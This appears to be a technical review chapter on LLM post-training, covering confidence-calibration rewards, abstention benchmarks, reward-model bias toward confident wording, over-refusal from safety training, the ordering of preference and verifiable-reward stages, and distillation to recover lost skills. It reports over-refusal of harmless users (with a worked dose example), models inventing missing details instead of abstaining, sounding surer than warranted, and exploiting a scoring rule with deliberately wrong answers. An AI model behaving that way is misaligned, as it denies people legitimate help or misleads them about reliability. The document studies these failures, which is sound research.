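This last property depends on the choice of penalty. Damani and colleagues prove that it holds for the Brier score but can fail for the logarithmic score, a common alternative that penalises a confident mistake without limit. With natural logarithms, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, given with a stated confidence of 50%, would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would earn 0.

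On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about a point. After training on maths, the RLCR model had an expected calibration error of 0.10 on three maths tests, compared with 0.26 for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, and the two models were almost equally accurate.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without such an analysis.

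The gains were smaller away from the training task. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. One variant began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. It was the best calibrated of the maths-trained models on other subjects, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, against 50.9% for RLCR alone. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning caused forgetting, which would fit the earlier evidence on training with another model's text.

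RLCR trains a model to state how uncertain it is rather than to abstain. Even an answer with a 10% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.01 if the model reports 10% confidence. The software or the reader then has to decide when to ignore such an answer.

### Questions with no definite answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some leave out necessary details or rest on a false premise, and others have no known answer. In the paper's introductory example, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without saying what the dog weighs, and a good reply asks for the weight. The main measure is recall, the share of the unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

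Two reasoning models, s1.1-32B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they were built on. They abstained less even on maths and science questions. When a question lacked necessary details, the reasoning models often invented them and solved the resulting problem. Letting s1.1-32B write longer traces raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

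Both models learned to reason by imitating traces, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a right-or-wrong reward. The open model Tülu 3 provides more direct evidence because its developers released a checkpoint from each stage. Abstention generally improved during supervised fine-tuning and again during preference training with DPO. It then got worse during the last stage, training on verifiable rewards. On questions with missing details, however, abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning.

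An 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified replies as abstentions or non-abstentions. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample of replies from two ordinary chat models. Replies from reasoning models may be harder to classify, so small differences deserve some caution, but classification errors probably don't explain a fall of 24%.

Models still seem able to recognise a bad question. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed uncertainty more in their traces than in their final answers, which were often definite anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, even a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) raised abstention without causing many more unnecessary abstentions.

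If the ability is suppressed rather than lost, a late stage might restore it with fairly little training. The improvement during Tülu 3's preference stage suggests that preference data can help, though that stage came before training on verifiable rewards. Qwen3-32B's gain on CounterFactQA during its last stage also suggests that a late stage can help, but that stage mixed several kinds of reward.

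### Whether preference training makes a model sound surer

OpenAI gave the best-known early example of the opposite effect in its 2023 report on GPT-4. The pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely, and post-training made the match much worse. The comparison covered all of post-training, so it doesn't separate the effect of preference rewards from that of supervised fine-tuning. It also measured the model's internal probabilities, which can differ from the confidence the model states. In later work cited by Damani and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found that preference-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their internal probabilities.

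Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied how chat models express certainty in words. They asked nine models multiple-choice questions with 49 different prompts. With ordinary prompts, the models almost never said how certain they were. When asked to, they used confident phrases more often than doubtful ones, and only 53% of the confident answers were right. The doubtful answers were right 32% of the time, so the wording gave some indication of accuracy.

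In the GPT-3 family, the pretrained and supervised models used more phrases expressing doubt than confidence, while the preference-trained model used more expressing confidence. To look for the cause, Zhou and colleagues had an open reward model score different ways of starting an answer about a capital city. Plain statements scored highest, averaging 4.03, followed by emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86.

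By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the plain and hedged averages means that 99.7% of raters would prefer the plain version. But in the datasets used to train the reward model, people chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. Training may have turned a slight dislike among raters into a severe penalty, although the reward model was trained on full answers and tested on openings alone.

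Readers tend to take plain statements as confident ones. In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the beginnings of an assistant's answers. The players relied on the assistant nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when it was emphatic, but chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged. A reward that only removes hedges can therefore make a model sound confident.

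Further rounds of the game suggest that false confidence does longer-lasting harm than false doubt. During the first 20 rounds, the assistant gave five confident wrong answers in one version and five hedged right answers in another. The misplaced hedges did more harm at first, with players making the right decision in 66% of those misleading rounds, compared with 76% for misplaced confidence. Once the assistant's wording had become reliable, players who had seen the misplaced hedges made the right decision 98% of the time, compared with 86% for those who had seen the misplaced confidence. Each group had just 25 players, and the answers were all capital cities.

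Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models respond to numerical confidence. They took pairs of answers from a standard reward-model benchmark and attached a random confidence score to each answer, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even if the answer was bad.

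The effect on trained models was less clear. Leng and colleagues write that preference training with PPO worsened calibration, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 comparisons for their Llama 3 model. For Mistral-7B answering without step-by-step reasoning, ECE rose on five of six tests, by less than 0.02 each time.

Rising accuracy explains much of Llama's apparent improvement in calibration. On the school maths test GSM8K, with step-by-step reasoning, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%. Preference training made it sound only slightly surer because its confidence was already close to 100%.

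Leng and colleagues then repaired the reward model by fine-tuning it to favour high confidence on the preferred answer in each pair and low confidence on the rejected one. This lowered Llama's ECE on GSM8K by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with training on the unrepaired reward model. The repair needs no answer key, but it relies on the preferred answers being good ones. A wrong answer that raters found convincing would still earn more reward with a high confidence score.

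Tests by Fein and colleagues showed that newer reward models still give lower scores to answers that express doubt. But training with a reward model that has this bias doesn't always make a language model more confident. In the training runs by Lamparth and colleagues, confidence rose only when the reward also penalised length.

### When safety training refuses too much

Safety training can make a model seem more cautious for reasons unrelated to what it knows. Developers need to test for over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a high refusal rate on harmful prompts can come from good judgement or from refusing everything. The short-refusal dataset behind the largest reasoning losses contained only harmful questions, so a model that refused every request would fit it perfectly. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by adding some answers to harmless questions.

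Even a small rise in over-refusal can affect many people. Suppose 1,000 users ask about dangerous doses and 20 of them intend harm. Before safety training, the model refuses 50% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Afterwards, it refuses 95% and 10%, respectively. It now answers 1 harmful request instead of 10, but turns away 98 harmless users instead of about 10.

Over-refusal may not always begin with safety training. In the audit by Kini and colleagues, reasoning models already refused far more ordinary ethics questions than instruction-tuned models did. Even a handful of safety examples can then increase over-refusal. A developer who tests only the finished model can't tell how much of it the last stage added.

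OpenAI changed its approach to refusals in 2025. Refusal training teaches a model to decide whether a request is acceptable, which is hard for the paracetamol question. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that trains the model on whether its answer is safe instead. The model first learns to reason about written safety policies through supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpful answers and penalises unsafe ones according to how serious the harm would be. The model can also earn reward by helping indirectly, for example by explaining why it can't give some details and suggesting a safer alternative.

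A simplified version of such a reward might subtract a severity score from a helpfulness score. If a flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 0 for severity, its reward is 0.1. A bare figure for a dangerous dose might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.3 for severity, for a reward of 0.3. An answer that adds the warning signs and a poison helpline number might score 0.9 and 0.1, for a reward of 0.8. Training would favour the careful answer without anyone having to label the question safe or unsafe.

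OpenAI tested the method in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5, which uses it, with o3, which learned to refuse. On prompts that could serve good or bad purposes, the method improved safety, and the unsafe answers that remained were less serious. Helpfulness rose substantially. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. The results concern safety and helpfulness, so they don't settle whether this kind of late stage preserves reasoning.

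*ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make refusals more useful by steering them towards explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses. A nursing student whom the model wrongly refused would get a better reply, but the model would still refuse.

### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and grades each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or an abstention. It calculates a model's hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of responses not graded correct. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gives 10 wrong answers and declines 30 has a rate of 10 / 40, or 25%.

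The rate varies between leading models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has 11%. But neither has the highest share of correct answers. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on that measure.

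Knowing more and guessing less are evidently separate skills. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68 right, but its net score of 46 implies about 22 wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Carbon scores higher because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. With no penalty for mistakes, Fable 5.1 would lead by about nine points.

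These figures count every wrong answer as a failure to abstain, even when the model had strong evidence for it. A high rate can therefore mean that a model guesses too readily or that it can't distinguish its guesses from well-supported answers.

The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The October version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so these two rates aren't directly comparable with the newer ones.

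None of this shows which training stage is responsible. A developer could lower the rate by penalising wrong answers during verifiable training, by rewarding abstention in a late preference stage, or perhaps by changing the system prompt. Outsiders can test Tülu 3 after each stage because its developers released the checkpoints, but only the companies can do this for the Gemini, Claude and GPT models.

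## Training on preferences first, last or together with verifiable tasks

Developers who worry that a late preference stage will weaken reasoning can train on preferences before the verifiable tasks or together with them. In Rufus-Air, preference training comes last.

| Order | What protects reasoning | What is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences last | A short stage, a KL penalty, careful choice of prompts | Reasoning, because no later stage repairs it |
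| Preferences first | Verifiable training afterwards | Style, admitting doubt and possibly safety |
| Together | Verifiable tasks throughout the stage | Whichever skill has the least weight in the mix |

Nobody seems to have tried all three orders from the same checkpoint with the same data, so the evidence comes from training recipes that also differ in many other ways.

### Preferences first in Nemotron-Cascade

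*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, each model went through five stages of reinforcement learning: preferences, instruction-following, maths, competitive programming and software repair. These are the scores after each stage for the 8-billion-parameter model that always writes a trace.

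| Test | Supervised | Preferences | Instructions | Maths | Code | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 86.4 | 85.6 | 90.2 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.2 | 67.3 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| ArenaHard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |

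The preference stage contained no maths or competitive programming, yet it raised LiveCodeBench scores by 10.6 points, over three times as much as the code stage. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to less repetition and padding. The supervised models tended to produce rambling responses, and small and medium-sized ones failed to finish 15 to 20% of their AIME attempts within 32,000 tokens. The preference stage capped responses at 12,000 tokens, and the reward model usually gave unfinished responses low scores.

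A preference stage that came after verifiable training probably couldn't repeat this gain. NVIDIA's maths stage also begins by shortening overlong reasoning traces, so there should be less rambling left to remove.

The team did run preference training on one such model, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, which had already learned maths and then code from verifiable rewards. The model scored about 3 points higher on AIME 2025 when trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model than with a 7-billion-parameter one, while its coding scores differed by less than a point. The smaller reward model led to longer answers. The comparison doesn't show how much either run changed the model's original scores, but it supports the experience with Rufus-Air that a less accurate preference reward does more harm to reasoning.

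The choice of prompts for the preference stage also affects reasoning. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues left maths problems in that stage, and performance on AIME 2025 dropped by 2%. They removed the problems because a reward model scores maths answers less reliably than a program that checks them.

The largest loss was in instruction-following, where the IFEval score fell by 20.8 points in the preference stage because the qualities that the reward model scored highly could conflict with strict formatting instructions. The next stage more than recovered the loss. In that stage, models that always write a trace received a reward of zero if an answer broke any instruction, and otherwise 1 plus a bonus between 0 and 1 from the reward model. In early runs, using only a checker for the reward had made answers worse, since a poor summary can still pass a test for being under 300 words.

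By the end of training, the model that trained on preferences first had also lost 4.1 of the 18.2 points it had gained from them on ArenaHard.

### Four reasons why earlier skills might survive

Wang and colleagues offer four reasons why reinforcement learning resists forgetting. Their own scores support each of them only in part.

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs, so it keeps producing old behaviour that still earns reward, but only if the new prompts bring that behaviour out. Requests for a summary of a certain length don't require competition maths, and the model in the table lost 2.8 points on AIME 2025 during the instruction stage. This drop isn't inevitable, since the 14-billion-parameter model and a second 8-billion-parameter model, which can answer with or without a trace, lost no points on it at that stage.

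Wang and colleagues also argue that training a model for reward, rather than for exact wording, produces updates that generalise across related tasks. Consistent with this, the maths stage raised the LiveCodeBench score by 2.2 points. But unwanted habits can generalise too. In the 8-billion-parameter model with two modes, instruction training shortened traces on programming problems by a further 20% and lowered accuracy by half a point.

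They argue that the rewards for preferences, instructions, maths and code overlap because all of them favour better answers, and that forgetting occurs when rewards conflict sharply on similar prompts. IFEval is a clear case of such a conflict, even though they list instruction-following among the overlapping domains. Scores on IFBench, another instruction-following test, rose slightly during the same stage. It would have been hard to predict from their argument which skill would suffer.

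The remaining reason is the design of the pipeline, which uses different prompts in each stage and moves from general skills to specialised ones. The drop in AIME scores from stray maths prompts supports keeping the prompts separate. The evidence on order is weaker. An earlier version of the recipe put maths and code before preferences, and the team switched because models started the maths stage stronger after preference training and needed fewer steps, not because the old order had damaged reasoning.

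Most later changes in scores on older skills were 3 points or less, and the team attributes many of them to variation between tests and checkpoints. These results fit the claim that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. But the experiment had no matching supervised stages, so it can't show which of the four reasons is responsible.

### A short preference stage in the middle

NVIDIA changed the order within months. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Its reinforcement learning begins with instruction-following, followed by a mixed stage of science questions, tool use and structured output. The model then goes through a round of on-policy distillation to restore lost skills, followed by training on preferences, long documents, competitive programming and software engineering.

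Yang and colleagues argue that no single order is best for every model. Better supervised data and harder tasks had changed how their model behaved, so they looked for the order that caused the least interference. Instruction training could still damage the qualities people prefer, but the new preference stage barely affected instruction-following, so it made sense to train on instructions first and repair the style later with preference training. The first Nemotron-Cascade team had tried this order and got much worse results.

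The preference stage itself had changed. The new reward model reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them, and it compares every pair among the 16 answers to each prompt. The stage lasted about 30 steps instead of about 800, which at 128 prompts per step means about 3,840 prompts instead of about 102,400. The team also added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.03 to protect other skills.

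The model seems to have kept its ability to follow instructions. It scored 83.1% on IFBench after instruction training, and the finished model scored 82.9%. Other stages, including the distillation, came in between, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference stage. It also doesn't show whether the short run, the penalty or the better reward model was responsible.

The two teams also disagree about whether to train on preferences with the reasoning trace on or off. In the first project, splitting each batch evenly between the two modes gave the best results on ArenaHard, maths and code. In the second, the same split sped up training and slightly raised some scores, but it damaged instruction-following so badly that the model couldn't fully regain its earlier level, so Yang and colleagues kept the trace on throughout. The order of the training stages may explain part of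 the disagreement. In the first project, the instruction stage came after preference training and raised the two-mode model's IFEval score by 40 points, which would have hidden most such damage.

Skills drifted even when the training stages were carefully ordered. Some stages of training on verifiable tasks shortened reasoning traces and reduced maths performance, so training on preferences early doesn't protect reasoning from every later stage.

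### Preference pairs chosen to teach reasoning

Allen AI's Tülu 3, a chat model from 2024, is an early open example of preference training followed by training on verifiable rewards. Its successor, OLMo 3, uses the same order for a reasoning model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the 32-billion-parameter version's scores at each checkpoint, including a later release in which the last stage ran for 2,300 steps instead of 750.

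| Test | Supervised | After DPO | Verifiable stage, 750 steps | Verifiable stage, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO raised all three maths and coding scores, but its data reflected little of what humans prefer. For the reasoning model, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer in each of the 200,000 pairs and the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, so the model mostly learned the difference between strong and weak reasoning. The gains don't show that training on preferences about tone or safety would also help with maths.

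The contrast between preferred and weak answers seems to matter more than the quality of the answers. When the OLMo team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter development model on the preferred answers alone, its average score across ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, paired with the weak ones, raised it to 72.9. The DPO model also had a higher pass@k on AIME, so the gain wasn't only in reliability. So training on stored answers from other models doesn't always damage reasoning, although it did in the chemistry experiment with SimPO.

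The team also tested whether the preference stage helped. On the same ten tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 71.9 after supervised and verifiable training, and 74.1 with DPO between the two. These were single runs, and none put DPO last, so they support including the stage but don't show where it should go.

The last stage put chat quality at risk. DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, but the last stage had erased that gain by step 2,300. The drop is very unlikely to be noise, because the standard deviation between repeated tests averaged 1.2 points. It occurred even though about a fifth of the prompts in the verifiable stage were general chat, scored by another language model. The 7-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score rose instead, from 50.6 to 52.1.

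### Training on everything at once

DeepSeek moved towards joint training. R1 was trained on reasoning in a separate stage, then on a mix of verifiable tasks and preferences in the final stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the makers of Qwen3 and MiMo copied this recipe. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model that learned reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in one stage of reinforcement learning lasting thousands of steps. DeepSeek says this balances skills and avoids the catastrophic forgetting common in multi-stage training.

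The two-weight model from earlier shows why this could work. Its reasoning loss is 0.5(4x² + 0.1y²), which is lowest when both weights are zero. Suppose a preference reward pushes x upwards with a constant slope of 0.4. In a separate preference stage, no reasoning gradient opposes that push, and by the time x reaches 0.5 the reasoning loss has risen by 0.5. If the same stage also trains on reasoning, the reasoning gradient of 4x cancels the preference slope at x = 0.1, so x stops there and the loss rises by only 0.02.

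In this example, joint training limits the damage but doesn't remove it, and how much remains depends on the weights. Doubling the weight on preferences moves the balance to x = 0.2 and quadruples the loss to 0.08. A developer who mixes rewards must decide how much each should count, which is harder when one reward comes from a checker and another from a model whose scores have an arbitrary scale.

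Some of DeepSeek's choices address this. It scores reasoning and agent tasks with programs and adjusts the scores for length and mixed languages. For general tasks, a reward model judges each answer against criteria written for that prompt. DeepSeek doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, so small differences in preference scores aren't scaled up into full-sized updates. It also varies the KL penalty by subject, after finding that a weak penalty or none can help with maths.

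V3.2 is only partly a product of joint training. DeepSeek first used large-scale reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in six areas, including maths and programming. The specialists then wrote training data for the final model. Before the joint stage began, that model already came close to the specialists' performance. DeepSeek's explanation for merging the stages is plausible, but the company reports no matching run with separate stages.

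Other teams have had uneven results with mixing. When the OLMo team trained on instructions alone, the model's AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose, whereas the full mixture preserved both in that experiment. Yang and colleagues saw no losses from combining science questions, tool use and structured output, but adding other subjects to their long-document stage hurt unrelated skills. Mixing also creates practical problems, because checking a maths answer is much faster than running a program against its tests, and a joint stage makes it harder to choose the best settings for each task.

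### Replaying earlier tasks

Replay is a compromise between separate and joint training. The stages stay in order, but each later stage includes some tasks from earlier ones. Replayed maths problems directly protect maths ability, unlike a KL penalty computed on preference prompts.

Phan and colleagues tested replay in the opposite direction, using general tasks to protect a model during reasoning training. They mixed tasks such as locating objects and reading text in pictures into the training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images and text. The table shows results for one image task and two maths tests.

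| Training | LISA (image segmentation) | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 24.9 | 40.7 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.2 | 22.1 | 36.1 |
| Replay, equal weights and KL penalty | 65.1 | 18.4 | 34.0 |
| Replay, changing weights (RECAP) | 67.2 | 25.1 | 40.8 |

Simple replay preserved the image skill but gave up part of the gain in maths. Adding a KL penalty reduced the maths scores further without improving the image score. RECAP, the team's own method, did best on all three tests. It adjusts the weight of each of K training objectives as follows:

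weight_k = K · e^(s_k / T) / Σ e^(s_j / T)

The score s_k is the sum of two terms. The first is the objective's average loss over the previous stretch of training divided by its current average loss, so it exceeds 1 while the loss is falling. The second measures how much the loss fluctuates. Easy objectives, such as using the right answer format, soon stop improving, so their weight falls and objectives that are still unstable get more.

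The temperature T controls how strongly the weights respond, and at the default of 5 they respond very little. If one of two objectives has stopped improving and is stable (score 1.0) while the other still fluctuates (score 1.3), their weights are 0.97 and 1.03. It is surprising that such small changes would add 4.7 points on MathVerse compared with equal weights. Larger adjustments early in training may account for some of the gain, but the scores have no error ranges, and repeated runs would make the result more convincing. The evidence for replay is stronger, because every version with replay kept the image score close to the original or raised it.

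The study didn't include preference rewards. For a late preference stage, the equivalent would be to replay maths and code while training on preferences. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a similar approach for CompassMax-V3-Thinking. Its developers trained the model first on maths, code and instruction-following, then on online shopping, tool use and general questions, keeping medium and hard problems from the first stage to prevent forgetting.

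Leaving out all the easy problems saves computation but removes a safeguard. A problem that the model always solves gives GRPO no training signal, but if later training causes one of eight attempts to fail, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, and the update immediately discourages the failure. Wang and colleagues used a compromise in their maths stage that needed little computation. They returned solved problems to the training set with a probability of 1%, in case the model had forgotten how to solve them.

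### Safety when verifiable training comes last

Training on maths and code might undo earlier preference and safety training, but the open recipes show no such loss in their overall safety scores. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the 405-billion-parameter model's average over six safety tests fell from 87.7 to 85.5 during preference training, then rose to 86.7 after verifiable training. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 reasoning model's safety score rose from 67.7 to 70.7 in the last stage.

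The larger OLMo 3 model improved far more, by 18.3 points between DPO and step 2,300. This is odd because the prompts for that stage covered maths, code, instructions and general chat, with no separate safety set. The language model that scored chat answers may have rewarded safer replies, better instruction following may have helped, or OLMo 3 may just have refused more often.

The results in earlier sections are less reassuring. After verifiable training, Tülu 3 abstained less, the smaller OLMo 3 model sided with users more often, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave more harmful answers on one large test. Phan and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models trained this way hallucinated more and were easier to jailbreak.

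Training on verifiable tasks can therefore leave refusals intact while weakening other kinds of caution. Both Nemotron-Cascade recipes end with code and software training. The main results for both recipes don't include a safety test, so those results can't show how much of the earlier safety training lasted.

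## Recovering lost reasoning and limiting the damage

If a late training stage weakens a model's reasoning, developers can try to repair the finished model by training it to imitate an earlier checkpoint or by averaging the two models' weights. They can also limit the damage during the stage by restricting how the weights change or by making part of the safety reward checkable. Several large developers now train models to imitate earlier checkpoints, but the recoveries they have measured are small. A repair that restores reasoning can also weaken refusals.

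### Learning from an earlier checkpoint

In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) answers a prompt, and another model (the teacher) supplies the probability it would have given each token the student chose. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues turn these probabilities into an advantage for each token:

a_t = log π_teacher(y_t | s_t) − log π_student(y_t | s_t)

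Here y_t is the token, and s_t is the prompt plus everything the student has written so far.

Suppose the student is working on the divisibility problem and has just added 33 and 19 to get 52. In one attempt it then writes "minus", which has a probability of 0.30 under the teacher and 0.10 under the student. The advantage is log(0.30/0.10), or +1.10, so training makes "minus" more likely. In another attempt it writes "so", which has a probability of 0.05 under the teacher and 0.20 under the student. The advantage is log(0.05/0.20), or −1.39, and training makes "so" less likely. Distillation can target the point where the student forgets to subtract the overlap, whereas GRPO would give every token in an attempt the same advantage, including the correct sums.

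The method needs a teacher that still has the lost skill and prompts that call for it, but no answer key or reward model. Yang and colleagues took three teachers from their training run, so all the models shared a vocabulary. The maths teacher was the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, which was already strong at maths. The second teacher had gone through preference training, and the third came from the stages on instructions, science questions and tool use. Each update used 128 prompts with four answers per prompt, and training usually converged within 40 to 50 steps.

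In a test with only maths prompts, the AIME 2025 score rose from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher. GRPO reached 91.0 after 25 steps from the same starting point. If each score averages 64 attempts per problem, as in the team's main results, the 2.1-point recovery is probably more than sampling noise, but the one-point lead over GRPO may not be.

Yang and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary preference training on ArenaHard v2.

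| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| Preference reward | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Preference reward | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation needed about a third as many steps, but that comparison leaves out the preference training its teacher needed first. Distillation therefore takes little compute when a suitable checkpoint already exists. ArenaHard can't distinguish clearer answers from more convincing mistakes, so these gains don't show whether false approval changed.

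This distillation came before Nemotron-Cascade 2's own preference stage, so it mainly repaired losses from earlier training. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a case closer to the problem of late damage. Distillation came last, after reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and general behaviour, because training on one objective after another had gradually weakened older skills. The final checkpoints of earlier stages serve as teachers, each on prompts from its own training set. The student writes one answer per prompt, in batches of 1,024 prompts, because the advantage no longer depends on comparing a group of answers. The description of this stage gives no before-and-after scores, so the size of the repair is unknown.

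Other developers have extended the idea. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 replaced a mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation from several teachers. This distillation compares the student's and teachers' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, which gives a fuller signal than scoring only the chosen token. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes using distillation to add skills rather than recover them. A small model learned from a larger one, Muse Spark, and its final results were consistently better when distillation came between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning than when that step was skipped.

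### Skills that imitation doesn't bring back

A distilled student can nearly match its teacher on the training tasks and still do worse than the original model elsewhere. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on three maths datasets, then distilled each copy into a fresh Qwen3-8B. The students reached 97% of their teachers' average score on the easier tests, GSM8K and MATH-500. On AMC and AIME competition problems, they scored 8.6 points below the original model. Their teachers had lost 11.4 points, so the students kept most of the loss.

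This result looks somewhat more general than it is because of how the researchers divided the tests. They counted a test as outside the training range if at least one GRPO teacher fell to 97% or less of the original model's score, which guaranteed some loss among the teachers. A further experiment is more convincing because its teacher, Qwen3-32B, was stronger and had not been through this narrow training. The students still ended up 3.0 points below the original model on the harder problems.

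Broader prompts helped when Wang and colleagues distilled the larger teacher on GSM8K. With 10% of the data drawn from a more varied maths set, the student beat the original model on all five tests. A developer who wants to recover competition maths should therefore include it in the prompts. The AIME scores are pass@8, however, so they don't show that the student solved problems more reliably.

The researchers also used the original model as a second teacher on coding prompts while a GRPO teacher taught school maths. The AIME 2025 score rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, slightly above the original model's 65.8%, and the GSM8K score fell by only 0.2 points. Five of eight scores outside the training range improved, so this form of replay helps, but not reliably.

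Combining skills was harder still. One student model learned coding and long-document reading from separate teachers and improved on all three tests of those skills. But on questions about long pieces of code, it stayed at the original model's 44%, while the teachers scored 50% and 58%. A model that learned maths from one checkpoint and safety from another might have the same difficulty. It could solve the divisibility problem and refuse plainly harmful requests, yet still answer a question about safe doses badly, because that takes calculation and judgement together.

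### Whether caution survives the repair

A checkpoint from before the safety stage is the obvious teacher for restoring lost reasoning, but it may also answer harmful requests. Even if developers use it only on maths prompts, distillation changes weights that refusals depend on. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless instructions made several families of models more likely to comply with harmful ones. The experiments didn't cover maths, code or reasoning data, and NVIDIA's results table for Nemotron-Cascade 2 has no safety scores, so the size of the risk when restoring reasoning is uncertain.

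A natural safeguard is to add a second teacher for safety. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a small model learned from a teacher that had acquired safety during pretraining. The small model gained much of the teacher's resistance to attack and largely kept its own usefulness. This worked when the student wrote the answers used in training, but training on the teacher's answers could leave it less robust than ordinary safety training did.

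The safety teacher can also be the same model with extra instructions. Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, gave a frozen copy of each model a safety prompt and had it score the unprompted model's answers. Across two families of reasoning models and five sizes, this balanced safety and reasoning better than training on stored answers from the model itself or an outside teacher. The advantage was largest in the smallest models, at 8.9 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model and 5.5 for Qwen3-0.6B. The updates were concentrated near the early tokens that determine whether the model complies, which may be why the rest of its reasoning changed less.

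Differences in style can still cause unwanted changes, so *EOPSA* (2026) applies the distillation loss only to tokens that matter for safety, such as those where an answer turns towards a refusal. Self-distillation is also slow because the student has to keep writing new answers. *ThinkSafe* instead generates all its safety examples in advance. On Qwen3-0.6B, it came close to self-distillation on both safety and reasoning in much less time.

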